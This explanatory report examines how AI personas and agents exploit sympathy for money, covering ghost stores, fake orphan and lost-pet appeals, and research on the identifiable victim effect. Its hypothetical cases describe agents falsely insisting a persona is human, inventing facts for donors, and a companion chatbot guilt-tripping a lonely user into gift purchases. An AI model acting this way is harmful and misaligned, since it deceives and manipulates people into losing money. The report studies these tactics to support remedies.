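# Legal and technical remedies for AI agents that exploit sympathy to extract money

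## What counts as an AI agent exploiting sympathy for money?

A sympathy appeal is a request for money based on the suffering or need of the asker or someone the asker represents. Beggars, hospitals, disaster funds and swindlers all make such appeals, as do shopkeepers who tell customers the shop is about to close. Until recently, a person had to write the letter, pose for the photograph or make the phone call. Generative AI, software that produces text, voices, images and video on request, now does most of this work. One operator can use it to make appeals for a failing workshop, a sick child and a lonely sweetheart in the same afternoon, and to hold the conversations that follow.

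### Personas, agents and companions

An AI persona is a character that someone presents through AI-generated text, voice, image or video as if it had a life, a history and needs. The persona is distinct from the software. Anthropic's essay *The persona selection model* compares personas to characters in a story, because one can discuss Hamlet's goals and beliefs without supposing that Hamlet exists. In *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain that a character's name, age, gender and past are text in a file, which the system loads when a session starts and uses to generate fitting replies. Whoever controls the file can rewrite it between sessions without changing the model. The same model can therefore play an old leatherworker in one window and an orphan's aunt in the next, so a court that wants to hold someone responsible has to look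 to the people who set up the characters.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests for such systems, finds no widely accepted definition of "agent" and uses five components: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. Here, an AI agent means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, such as holding conversations and asking for payment, with little human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, gives "make money" as an example of the broad goals that an agent must be able to break into smaller ones. An agent given that goal, but not told how to pursue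 it, might well tell a hard-luck story even if nobody asked it to.

A scam can use an AI persona without an AI agent. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a fraud in which the scam's staff pasted their targets' messages into ChatGPT and had it reply as an invented character, so people controlled the exchange. An agent can also ask for money openly, as software, with no invented life story.

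A companion chatbot is an AI system built to sustain a personal relationship with a user over many conversations. Fabes and colleagues define the category by the main purpose of the design, which excludes a general assistant that someone happens to grow attached to. The relationship may be a friendship, a mentorship, a family tie or a romance, according to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), and many products let users choose the character's background, personality and voice. A user who makes these choices helps create the fiction, so it is harder to say that it deceived her.

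### When is an appeal to sympathy honest?

Pity is often a good reason to give, so appealing to emotion is not enough to make a request exploitative. A child's hunger is a reason to pay for the child's food, though a seller's arthritis does not show that a bag is well sewn. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) makes the same point with graphic pictures of what smoking does, which are not obviously manipulative even when they teach the smoker nothing new.

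Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Some hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. Others see it as trickery, in which the manipulator induces a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation, such as guilt in someone who has done no wrong. Still others see it as pressure, as when a friend threatens to sulk or withdraw his friendship unless he gets his way. An appeal for an invented orphan is trickery, while a companion character that sulks is applying pressure, possibly without creating any false belief.

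Manipulation probably does not have to be hidden, although one influential theory defines it as hidden influence. If hiding were all that made manipulation wrong, a label would fix it. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people can hardly fail to notice when they are being guilt-tripped or nagged. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds that the theory shifts the burden onto victims, who must learn to be more alert while the manipulator carries on. Klenk instead defines manipulation as influence that someone chooses because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to act. By this definition, a firm can manipulate its customers without intending to, for example by letting software test many versions of a page and automatically keep the one that sells best. The drawback of this definition is its breadth, since advertisers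 and charities choose much of their copy in a similar way.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats deception as a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. It also distinguishes the harm of the process, which subverts a person's reasoning even when the attempt fails, from the harm of the outcome, which occurs when the person acts against her own interest. Legal rules divide similarly, with some forbidding the tactic and others applying only after someone has suffered a loss.

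As a working test, an AI agent exploits sympathy for money when its appeal is deceptive or manipulative. An appeal is deceptive when it creates a false belief that bears on the decision to give, and manipulative when it gets money by means other than the reasons for giving. An appeal is honest when the need exists, the money will go towards it, and a person who declines loses nothing except the chance to help.

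### Four things that may be false

An appeal for money can be false in four ways. The speaker may not be human, the story may not have happened, the money may not go where the speaker promises, and the speaker may not have the feelings it shows. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a human swindler can tell an invented story, and a charity's software can tell a true one.

In *Robot Betrayal*, the philosopher John Danaher sorts deception by machines according to what it is about. He sees nothing new in falsehoods about the outside world, which would include an invented story or a lie about where the money goes, and thinks the ethical rules for human deceivers should apply to them. Falsehoods about the machine itself are harder to deal with. Whether the speaker is human is at least a plain question of fact, and bot-disclosure laws address it by requiring an automated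 account or AI system to reveal that it is not human.

Scholars disagree about whether a machine's show of emotion is deceptive. Danaher argues that it usually isn't, because behaviour is the best evidence we have of anyone's inner life, including other people's. On his view, a person may take rich and consistent signs of affection at face value. Fabes and colleagues write that between messages there is no continuing subject who "waits, misses, anticipates, or cares", and that a companion's good-morning greeting comes from a separate scheduling system that prompts the model to write one. Users are often unsure. Participants in *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) wondered whether the warmth they received was real or simulated.

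Danaher's argument looks weakest when applied to the company that runs the product. The argument concerns what an onlooker may believe from behaviour, but the company has better evidence because it can read the persona file and the instruction that triggered the sad message. Loneliness that appears only beside a purchase button would also fail his own requirement of consistency. He recommends asking whose motives the signals serve, a question he takes from *Cyrano de Bergerac*, a play in which one man writes love letters that another signs. A companion's plea for a gift serves the company that wants to make the sale.

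Different laws cover these falsehoods. Consumer law covers an invented story used to sell something, if the false fact is material, meaning likely to affect the buyer's choice. Charity law and fraud law cover false claims about where the money goes. It is not settled which law covers simulated feeling. It could fall under rules against unfair practices or the newer laws on companion chatbots, which can restrict a tactic, such as a plea when the user tries to leave, without deciding whether software can be lonely. A remedy may therefore correct one false belief and leave the others untouched. For example, a donor who reads a notice that software wrote the message still doesn't know whether the child it describes exists.

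### From story to cash-out

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) uses three stages to describe the scams of a network in Cambodia: the "ping" (outreach), the "zing" (stirring emotion) and the "sting" (extracting money). This model ends when the victim pays. A model with five stages is more useful for comparing remedies: story, trust, request, payment and cash-out.

The scheme begins when someone creates a character, its pictures and its troubles, and presents them to the public. AI companies can refuse to produce the material or can close the account. Platforms can check who is behind an advertisement. Provenance marking, which uses metadata or watermarks to record that AI made or altered a picture, can warn viewers if it survives copying. These measures are applied before anyone has lost money, so the people applying them have little evidence except words and images. A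 plea for a real orphan reads much like a plea for an invented one. Klenk points out more generally that the same sentence may be a guilt trip in one conversation and harmless in another.

An agent may build trust within minutes in the comments under a post, or over weeks of private chat. Bot-disclosure laws and most rules for companion chatbots apply at this stage, as does any monitoring of the conversation by the company that runs the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names two obstacles to such monitoring, which are the need to define manipulation and the need for access to what the model writes. If an operator runs a freely downloadable model on his own machines, nobody else has that access.

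Consumer law and charity law mostly apply once the story is used to request money, because someone has then said something false in order to be paid. The maker of an app can add a technical control at the same stage by barring the app's characters from asking for money. Banks, card networks, app stores and crowdfunding sites then carry the payment. They can verify the recipient, delay a transfer, warn the payer or reverse a charge, but they usually see only the amount and the account, not the story behind the payment.

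In cash-out, the operator turns the payment into money he can spend, for instance through cryptocurrency or bank accounts that other people lend or sell him. At this stage investigators can trace the funds, courts can freeze them, and prosecutors can bring charges. The evidence is strongest by then, but the money may already be gone. A registered company just deposits the payment in its own bank account, so the defendant is easy to find.

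### Four examples

The cases below are hypothetical. In each, the people who pay live in the United States and the European Union.

*(a) The orphan.* An anonymous account on a social network posts AI-generated photographs of Mira, an invented seven-year-old who has supposedly lost both parents in an earthquake and needs an $18,000 operation. An AI agent writes the posts and answers private messages as Mira's aunt. When a donor asks whether she is a real person, the agent replies that she is. The operator, an individual whose name the platform does not know, told the agent to raise as much as it could and checks on it once a week. Over six weeks, 800 people give a total of $40,000, at first through a crowdfunding page and later in cryptocurrency. No charity is involved, and the operator keeps all the money.

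*(b) The workshop.* A registered trading company runs an online shop in the name of Henrik, a fictional 71-year-old leatherworker who is closing his workshop because of arthritis and hopes his last bags will find good homes. The company made his face, voice and farewell letter with AI. Such a business is a ghost store, an online shop that poses as a small local business, often one about to close, and ships cheap goods from elsewhere. Each bag costs $89. The listing describes the leather and measurements correctly but says Henrik sewed every bag by hand. A factory abroad makes the bags for $11 each and ships them to the buyers. They are usable, and similar ones sell elsewhere for about $25. An AI agent answers customers' emails as Henrik. Customers who want a refund must pay the postage back to the factory, and nothing on the site mentions AI.

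*(c) The companion.* A company sells a companion chatbot for $12 a month. The sign-up page and a line above every chat say that the character, Leo, is an AI. A 34-year-old woman who lives alone has talked to Leo every night for three months. When she types goodnight, Leo answers that he will be lonely unless she buys him a bouquet for $10. The payment screen explains that the bouquet is a picture in the chat and that the company is the seller. No employee wrote Leo's sentence. The company set the system to increase gift sales, and the software kept whichever wordings sold the most. She buys fourteen gifts in a month, for $140. Where a rule depends on age, we assume instead that the user is 15.

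*(d) The charity.* A registered charity that runs children's clinics uses an AI agent to chat with past donors. The agent writes as Grace, a mother whose daughter the charity treated. Grace is real, the treatment took place, and she agreed in writing that the charity could use her story, but she wrote none of the messages. The chat window does not mention AI, though the charity's privacy page does, and the agent says it is software if a donor asks. When donors ask about things Grace's account leaves out, the agent answers anyway. It tells one donor that the daughter has started school, which nobody at the charity has checked. That donor gives $50. The money goes to the clinics, as the agent promised, and none goes to Grace.

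The examples differ in which of the four claims are false:

| Example | The speaker is human | The story happened | The money goes where promised | The speaker has the feelings it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The orphan | False, and the agent insists on it | False | False | False: there is no aunt to worry |
| (b) The workshop | False | False | False by implication: no retiring craftsman receives it | False: there is no Henrik |
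| (c) The companion | Not claimed: the app says that Leo is an AI | Leo's life is open fiction | True | Disputed |
| (d) The charity | False by implication, though admitted on request | True, apart from details that the model adds | True | Perhaps true of Grace, who did not write the words |

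## How have AI personas been used to sell goods and collect donations?

Reporters, regulators and consumer groups have documented many AI personas that sell goods but far fewer that collect donations. This may be partly because a cheated buyer eventually opens the parcel and complains, while someone who donated to an invented orphan may never have reason to doubt the story.

### Shops that are always closing down

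A ghost store can operate without AI, using only a sad story, a web page and some money for advertising. The British consumer organisation Which? describes one such store, Thompson Oxford, in *Shoppers lured in by bogus fashion boutique*. Its supposed owner announced in a paid Facebook post, with "a heavy heart and tears in my eyes", that the boutique could no longer compete with larger shops. The business claimed to be 30 years old, but according to Which? its website had existed for a month.

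In July 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) issued public warnings about the operators of four such websites, Everly Melbourne, Willow & Grace Adelaide, Sophie & Claire and Double Bay Boutique. It alleged that they posed as local shops about to close, when they were overseas businesses with no imminent plans to close, and that they drop-shipped poor-quality clothes and shoes. A drop-shipper holds no stock and has a supplier send each order directly to the buyer. The ACCC estimated that it had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers since the start of 2025, and suspected many more were operating. These retailers tend to close and reopen under the name of another suburb or town, which makes any count of them uncertain.

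AI plays a small part in these warnings. The ACCC lists AI-generated pictures of the owners or staff among the signs of a ghost store, and uses a web address from Double Bay Boutique to show how a picture's origin can be revealed. But its allegations are about where the shops were, whether they were closing and what they sold. A regulator has little need to prove how the owner's portrait was made if it can show that the shop isn't in Melbourne.

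The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* describes C'est La Vie, a jeweller that a couple called Eileen and Patrick had supposedly run in Birmingham, England, for 29 years. The adverts said that Patrick had died and his grieving widow was holding an 80%-off clearance sale. Customers complained of receiving "lumps of resin", and the returns address was in China. Mark Lee, a professor of AI at the University of Birmingham, thought the photographs of the couple "a little bit too perfect and staged to be real", though this was his impression rather than the result of a forensic test. Soon after the BBC first approached the company, the operator declared everything sold out, renamed the shop "Alice and Fred" and then changed the name back.

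Deanna Newman, who owns the real C'est La Vie in Ontario, told the Associated Press (2026) that the impostors' angry customers had left complaints and bad reviews that hurt her sales. One of her own buyers also sent condolences on the death of her son, a story made up for the impostors' advertising. That buyer had received genuine jewellery, but had bought it partly out of pity.

The Associated Press also examined Melia & Co, whose adverts featured Nola Rene, a 72-year-old Swedish knitter selling her last sweaters. One advert had the word "advertorial" at the top and a disclaimer at the bottom that the people in the photographs were models. If so, Nola is a conventional advertising fiction, not an AI persona. At least three other sites sold the same "hand-knitted" sweaters.

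The best evidence about the goods comes from test purchases by Which?, described in Hannah Walsh's *The bogus boutiques ripping off shoppers*. Which? identified 20 suspect shops and ordered clothes from four of them. Everything came from China, and none of it matched its picture. A cardigan advertised as knitted was polyester printed with a picture of knitting. The clothes cost £200 in total, and Which? found what appeared to be the same items on online marketplaces for less than £40. Two of the shops replied that they were legitimate businesses working with foreign suppliers. The shops misled buyers about the clothes and about who was selling them. Walsh accepts that drop-shipping is an ordinary way to trade and isn't misleading in itself.

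These shops advertise heavily. Avery & Rose, supposedly a family business closing after 26 years, had posted more than 2,500 sponsored adverts on Facebook and other Meta platforms since July 2025. A genuine boutique that Which? used for comparison had posted 170 in the same period. Walsh found no record of Avery & Rose in the British company register or in the two cities where it claimed to trade.

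### Craftsmen in tears

ABC News identified dozens of online retailers that used AI pictures and videos to pose as craftspeople or struggling small shops. *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers* (Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, each supposedly run by a cap-maker who was retiring after decades and had to clear his stock. Denny Svehla, an Illinois musician who has been in business for 50 years, saw one of these pitches, ordered caps and added a tip. He became suspicious when the tracking notice showed the caps leaving mainland China.

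Most ghost stores combine a sad story with a steep discount and a deadline, so a sale alone doesn't show which of them persuaded the buyer. But Svehla added a tip to the asking price, which is hard to explain as bargain-hunting. When ABC News asked whether George exists, a representative of George's Caps did not answer and instead objected to the assumption that foreign-made goods are inferior. That objection is fair as far as quality goes, but Svehla had also paid to help a man at the end of his career.

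Other appeals in the ABC investigation relied on disaster. One clothing retailer posted a picture of its shopfront with shattered glass and police tape, and announced a sale. A lamp boutique called Aluné said it was closing after two decades in New York, but reporters who visited its address, between Chanel and Versace, found no trace of it. ABC News relied on experts and online detection tools to establish that AI had produced the material, and both can be wrong. Its clearest evidence is four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men recite the same script in what seems to be the same garage.

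In one video, an AI persona called Aliyah, a Black woman in country-and-western clothes, weeps because nobody is buying the belt buckles she makes by hand. She hopes that white women will watch for 13 seconds to save her business. The Verge's *AI grifters are creating fake Black people to sell Shein junk* reports that the video had 6.5 million views and almost 30,000 comments. A near-identical character, Amaya, offered a buckle for $40 that the fast-fashion site Shein sold for $9.08.

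The Verge found dozens of TikTok accounts with similar stories, most of them no more than two months old, selling mugs, crochet bags and cardigans as well as buckles. Some of the characters were Native American, Hispanic or white, but the Black women drew the most views. The accounts reused the same scenes. In one, a white woman throws coffee over Amaya's stall at a fair, and another account repeats the scene with a Black girl and a cardigan. Tempest Henning, a philosopher at Fisk University, told The Verge that such scenes invite viewers to prove they aren't like the woman with the coffee. The videos therefore appeal partly to solidarity. India Cater-Campbell, a Black woman preparing to open a café in Seattle, wanted to buy a buckle to support another Black businesswoman, but gave up because she couldn't find the link to the shop.

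There is good evidence that these accounts used AI. Some labelled their own videos as AI-generated. In Aliyah's video, she wipes away part of a tear and the rest vanishes, and the hands holding up the buckles are white. The number of such accounts is less certain. Jeremy Carrasco, who directs an organisation that detects AI video, estimates that his team finds up to 100 accounts a day trying to sell products through AI characters, but that figure isn't limited to accounts that tell hard-luck stories.

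Which? investigated a smaller group of seven accounts across Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, whose videos had hundreds of thousands of views in total. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* says only that the characters appear to be AI-generated. The case against the sellers rests more on how they swapped characters. One account showed a young boy who couldn't sell his cardigans, and then a man who couldn't sell his inflatables. The website that sold the inflatables also sold the boy's cardigans, and its photographs of satisfied customers matched pictures posted elsewhere online under other names.

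Semafor's *AI fuels a social media marketing scam* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which Instagram and TikTok accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers posted AI videos of teenagers being bullied for selling Christian clothing. The videos lacked the AI labels that both platforms require. Semafor could not find out who ran the accounts or whether buyers received anything, so these may have been ghost stores or simple theft.

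The investigative outlet Indicator traced close to 8,000 videos, with at least 107 million views, to a single coordinated scheme much larger than any of these. The scheme used AI tools at every step. Its characters posed as employees of chains such as Aldi and Walmart and offered a non-existent gift card to people who handed over their personal details. They appealed to thrift rather than pity, but the same methods would work equally well for a character posing as an orphan or a leatherworker.

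### Orphans, patients and lost dogs

Much of the evidence on donations comes from official warnings. Digital Watch's *AI scam targets donors with fake orphan images* covers a warning in Cambodia about fraudsters who post AI-generated pictures of orphans and grieving families with QR codes for payment. The country's Anti-Cyber Crime Department named one Facebook account, "Khmer Khmer", whose stories included a wife who could not afford a coffin. In the United Arab Emirates, police warned of "e-begging" during Ramadan, the Muslim month of fasting, when people give more to charity. According to Nukta's *UAE authorities warn of AI-powered e-begging scams during Ramadan*, fraudsters used AI to produce pictures and videos of sick children and elderly patients, as well as forged hospital papers and emotional voice messages. Some residents paid. Neither outlet reports how many people gave or how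 much, and outsiders can't easily check the officials' judgement that AI made the pictures.

Some AI personas are animals. LA County Animal Care's *When Compassion Is Manipulated* describes invented shelter dogs with exaggerated sad eyes, posted with messages saying that the animal will die within hours unless someone acts. It isn't always clear how the pages that post them make money. The photographer Sophie Gamand, in *ON THE RISE*, suspects that one such page may have diverted donations, or may only have collected the bonuses that Facebook pays for popular posts, in which case the people who responded gave it attention but no money.

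The fraud against owners of lost dogs is better documented, because each victim knows exactly what the scammer sent. Popular Science's *Scammers use AI-generated images of lost dogs to target pet owners* describes the pattern. An owner posts photographs of a missing pet, and a stranger soon sends a picture of what looks like the same animal, injured and awaiting surgery, and demands money for the operation. As an animal-care expert explains in KTVU's *Heartbroken Bay Area pet owner searching for lost dog*, the pictures look convincing because the scammers base them on the owner's photographs. Each picture has to convince only one person who already loves the dog, whereas Mira's story has to move thousands of strangers a little.

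A Florida family received several pictures of their dog Archer on an operating table, with a demand for nearly $2,800. They were about to pay when they looked up the clinic and found that it didn't exist. Their adult children then told them that the image was probably AI-generated, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. FOX 35 Orlando's *AI-generated images used in scam targeting owners of missing dog* adds that the dog's fur looked wrong and that an X-ray was dated 2022. Popular Science describes another case, in which a man was about to leave for the vet when he saw his dog Hazel sitting unharmed in the yard.

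### The same appeals without AI

Scammers were already targeting the owners of lost pets in 2017, but they struggled to prove that they had the animal. *Pet Owners* (Price, 2017) reported a warning from the Better Business Bureau, an American non-profit that collects complaints about businesses. It said that people who claimed to have found a pet would explain why they couldn't send a photograph by saying that their phone was broken or that they were away from home. Scammers no longer need that excuse because AI can generate the photograph, though the fraud could succeed without one. AARP's *Lost But Not Found* describes a family who paid $2,000 after a caller claiming to be from a humane society said that a car had hit their missing cat.

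Appeals for sick children show a similar change, though fraudsters still use the older method of stealing a real child's photographs. Stefan Janjić's *Fake Humanitarian Action* (2026) examines adverts in Serbian in which a mother called Angela begged for help to save her daughter Ana from cancer. The girl in the photographs was Lada, a Russian child whose real appeal had closed the previous November after raising slightly more than €50,000. The fraudulent site asked for €653,000. Janjić attributes the site's fluent Serbian to language models, but he infers this from the prose, which is awkward in the shorter phrases.

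Fact-checkers could expose Ana because the photographs showed a real child, Lada, whose mother had given an interview and whose foundation had announced the end of the campaign. If software had generated the pictures, there would have been no original photograph to find and nobody to contradict the story. Inventing a child spares a real family the theft of its pictures, but it also deprives investigators of one of their best methods, tracing photographs to their source. That method still works for goods, which sellers have to get from a supplier. Which? exposed boutiques it suspected by searching for their product photographs and finding the same items on AliExpress, Amazon and Temu.

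AI has also made it cheaper to replace a character. The Verge found online tutorials that teach sellers to copy a successful video's script with a chatbot, produce variants and replace the real person with an invented one, all without getting product samples or paying a performer. Sellers can switch characters the next day if, for example, crocheting boys sell better than weeping women. They can also choose characters who resemble their audience, although Carrasco attributes much of this matching to the platforms' algorithms, which tend to show Black women AI-generated Black characters and Asian viewers Asian ones.

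Most of these characters perform without conversing with anyone. The clearest exception is the accounts The Verge examined, which used automated replies to answer viewers' comments, sometimes imitating African American speech. The reports on lost dogs describe calls, messages and pictures, but give no sign that software makes the calls or writes the messages. Evidence of longer conversations comes mainly from romance-baiting, in which fraudsters build affection or friendship for weeks before they ask for money. Henrik's portrait and farewell letter have close counterparts in real shops. The agents that answer his email and write as Mira's aunt go further than anything reporters have documented in sales and donation frauds, although current models could easily do both.

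### What the loss figures count

No official figure isolates money lost to AI personas. Which? cites UK Finance, the banking trade body, for the nearest British figure, a record £118.1 million lost to purchase scams in 2025. That total is based on bank data and covers online purchases of all kinds in which the buyer received nothing, or something very different from what he expected, whether or not anybody used AI or told a sad story. It may also undercount losses to AI personas, because a buyer who is happy with the product and never learns that the seller's persona was invented will not complain to his bank.

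American figures give the number of people affected or reports filed, not the amount of money lost. An April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by the Associated Press, found that about 36% of Americans had bought something online that never arrived or was counterfeit and had not been refunded. According to News 12's *Scammers exploit missing pets with fake photos and demands for money* (2026), the Better Business Bureau received 680 reports of pet scams in 2022 and 2,278 in 2024. The Bureau says that scammers now use AI pictures, but its totals don't count those cases separately, so they don't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

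Prices are the best guide to what individual operations earn. Amaya's buckle cost more than four times what Shein charged, and the clothes that Which? bought cost at least five times the marketplace price. Henrik's mark-up over similar bags is smaller than either. The sellers also have to cover advertising from these mark-ups, and Walsh doubts that any single sale earns them much. Makers of AI videos sometimes publish their own figures. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* mentions a man who claims to have made $67,420 from one video for a food supplement, but the figure comes from the title of his YouTube video offering to explain how. None of the investigations established how many parcels a ghost store sends out or how many of its customers ask for refunds.

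## Does one named victim draw more money than many?

Fraudsters who collect for sick children usually show one child, and so do many honest charities. Both act on the belief that people give more to one specific person in need than to unnamed or numerous people, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. If the effect is strong, generative AI makes it easy to exploit. Several small experiments published between 2003 and 2006 found a large effect, but bigger and more careful tests have since found almost none.

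### From Baby Jessica to the laboratory

In a 1968 essay on the value of preventing a death, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the death of a particular person brings "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is only a statistic. The usual example is Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell down a well in Texas in 1987, and whose family received more than $700,000 from the public. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, add that people gave more than $48,000 to rescue a dog stranded on a ship near Hawaii.

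Such cases don't show why people gave, because Jessica was very young and in mortal danger, and donors knew a good deal about her. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) lists four explanations from earlier research. An identified victim is more vivid than a statistical one. Her need is certain rather than probable. The harm to her has already happened, which makes people think about blame and responsibility. She is also a group of one, so saving her saves the whole group. Only this last explanation had strong support at the time. People are more troubled by ten deaths in a village of 200 than by ten deaths in a country of millions.

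Small and Loewenstein tested whether identifying a victim affects giving when it conveys no information about them. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half of them lost the money in a draw. Each student who kept the money could then share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others decided first, knowing they would draw it immediately afterwards. Those who drew first gave about 60% more.

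The researchers then approached 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, paid them $5 for a survey, and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes. One version said that the charity had already chosen a family from a list, and the other said that it would choose one. Neither version identified the family. People gave about a quarter more when told that the family had already been chosen. Neither this result nor the laboratory result is very secure. In the laboratory, everyone in a session received the same version, so the 76 students' responses were not independent, and the Habitat result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

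Small, Loewenstein and Slovic paid people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 to complete a survey and gave them a letter from the charity Save the Children about hunger in Africa. Some letters had a photograph and short description of a little girl, while others had figures, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The letters about the girl brought in more than twice as much money. However, the letters differed both in the number of victims and in whether they showed a face, so either difference could explain the result.

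Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of victims and how much information they gave about them. They asked 247 students at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem to imagine helping either one sick child or a group of eight. In both cases, the victims would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. Some students learned nothing more, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages, names and faces. The full description raised the amount students offered to one child but made no difference for eight. Students offered more to one child with a name and a face than to all eight together.

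| Experiment | People | Versions compared | Mean gift | Real money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Loewenstein, laboratory | 76 | Recipient already drawn / not yet drawn | $3.42 / $2.12 | Yes |
| Small and Loewenstein, Habitat letter | 234 | Family already chosen / not yet chosen | $2.93 / $2.33 | Yes |
| Small and colleagues, first study | 121, half of whom first read a lesson on the effect | Girl / figures, without the lesson | $2.83 / $1.17 | Yes |
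| Small and colleagues, third study | 159, in three groups | Girl / figures | $2.38 / $1.14 | Yes |
| Kogut and Ritov, first study | 247, in eight groups | One child with age, name and photograph / one child without | 83.90 / 47.17 shekels | No |
| Kogut and Ritov, second study | 112, in four groups | The same | 52.90 / 36.10 shekels | No |
| Kogut and Ritov, third study | 78 | One identified child / eight identified children | 6.37 / 3.22 shekels | Yes |

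Only about 30 people read each version in Kogut and Ritov's first study, and their answers varied enormously. Students who knew only a single child's age offered 26 shekels on average, less than those who knew nothing about the child, which is hard to explain except by chance. The third study used real money, but every child in it had a name and face, so it tested whether the number of victims mattered, not whether identifying them did.

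### What happened when others repeated the experiments

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, describe how the evidence weakened. In 2016 Lee and Feeley published a meta-analysis that pooled 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. On standard assumptions, this means that if we pick at random one person who saw an identified victim and one who did not, the first gives more about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The equivalent figure for the girl in Small and colleagues' first study is above 70.

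Even 53 may be too high. Journals prefer striking results, so experiments that find no effect often go unpublished, which inflates the published average. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the studies in the meta-analysis and found moderate evidence of this publication bias. After correcting for it, they estimated the correlation at 0.002, which lowers the 53 to 50.1. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. One of the largest studies in the set, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004.

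Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the little girl, using hypothetical donations. The entry *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's online atlas of replications records the attempt as a failure. In the original, the choice of letter accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts, after controlling for the lesson. In the replication it accounted for none, and the margin of error ruled out anything much above 0.3%.

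Majumder and colleagues then repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with 2,003 Americans recruited online, keeping 1,835 after applying exclusion rules set in advance. The original had found that a name and a face increased giving to one child but not to eight, a pattern that accounted for about 6% of the variation. The replication found no such pattern. People said they would give about $3 of an imagined $5 whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not the children had names and faces. They offered slightly less to children described as Russian than to children described as American. Sellers who choose AI characters to resemble their audience may therefore be using a more reliable method than giving a victim a name and a face.

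A wider review came to the same conclusion about identified victims. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes the review, led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam, which checked whether fundraising tactics still work when other researchers test them. The identifiable victim effect did not replicate in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. About 40% of all the replications in the review failed to reach the original conclusion.

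### How good are the replies?

Deborah Small still defends the effect. In a 2023 interview on the podcast Social Science Bites, she said that a specific hungry child tends to bring in more money than a statistic about tens of thousands.

The best objection to the failed replications is that they asked people to imagine giving, whereas Small's participants held five one-dollar bills. Small and Loewenstein suggested in 2003 that hypothetical gifts engage people's emotions less, after a follow-up questionnaire showed no difference in sympathy between their two Habitat letters. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on whether charts can move people to compassion, also distinguishes hypothetical donations from real ones. But the objection doesn't apply to the replication by Majumder and colleagues, because the study they repeated was also hypothetical. It also doesn't explain the failures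 in field studies.

Majumder and colleagues admit that their answer scale may have hidden a difference. Kogut and Ritov had let students name any sum, but participants in the replication could choose only whole dollars from zero to five, and in one version about 36% chose the maximum. The replication's photographs were also slightly distorted. Both are reasonable grounds for doubt about this one experiment, but they don't affect the reanalysis of earlier studies.

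The sample is another possible explanation, since paid online workers may not react like students in Jerusalem. Majumder and colleagues answer that results from such workers have often been similar to those from representative samples of Americans, and that an effect confined to particular students would have little practical importance. Culture might still matter. In *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015) found that people with collectivist values, which stress interdependence, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight. But Americans are generally thought to be individualists, so if culture were the explanation, the effect should have been stronger in the replication.

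There is probably no general effect large enough for a fundraiser to rely on. A smaller one may exist when the appeal shows a photograph of a single child and the donations are real money. The 2016 meta-analysis found a correlation of about 0.10 for appeals that identified one victim. Its most reliable results came from appeals for photographed children in poverty, though publication bias may have inflated those too. Even so, the appeal for Mira, the invented orphan who needs an operation, closely resembles the kind for which the effect is most likely to exist.

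### Why a sad story may work anyway

Mira's story could still work even if names and faces add nothing. The experiments compare one appeal with another, but the man behind Mira has no true appeal to make, so his alternative is to ask strangers for money without giving a reason. The people who offered $3 to unnamed sick children were responding to illness, youth and the chance to save a life, all of which he can invent. The $3 was hypothetical and probably more than they would really have given, but it suggests that much of an appeal's force may come from the need it describes.

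People may give partly because another's need distresses them. In Kogut and Ritov's second and third studies, people who felt more worried, upset and sad gave more, in both hypothetical and real donations. Sympathy and compassion did not predict gifts in either study, although Majumder and colleagues found that these feelings and distress were both associated with larger offers. These are correlations, and soft-hearted people may simply feel more and give more. If distress does cause giving, people may give partly to relieve their own discomfort. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, includes the guilt that people expect to feel if they refuse among the emotions that researchers have proposed as explanations. Leo, the companion chatbot that will supposedly be lonely without a $10 bouquet, gives its user a reason to feel guilty and an inexpensive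 way to relieve that guilt.

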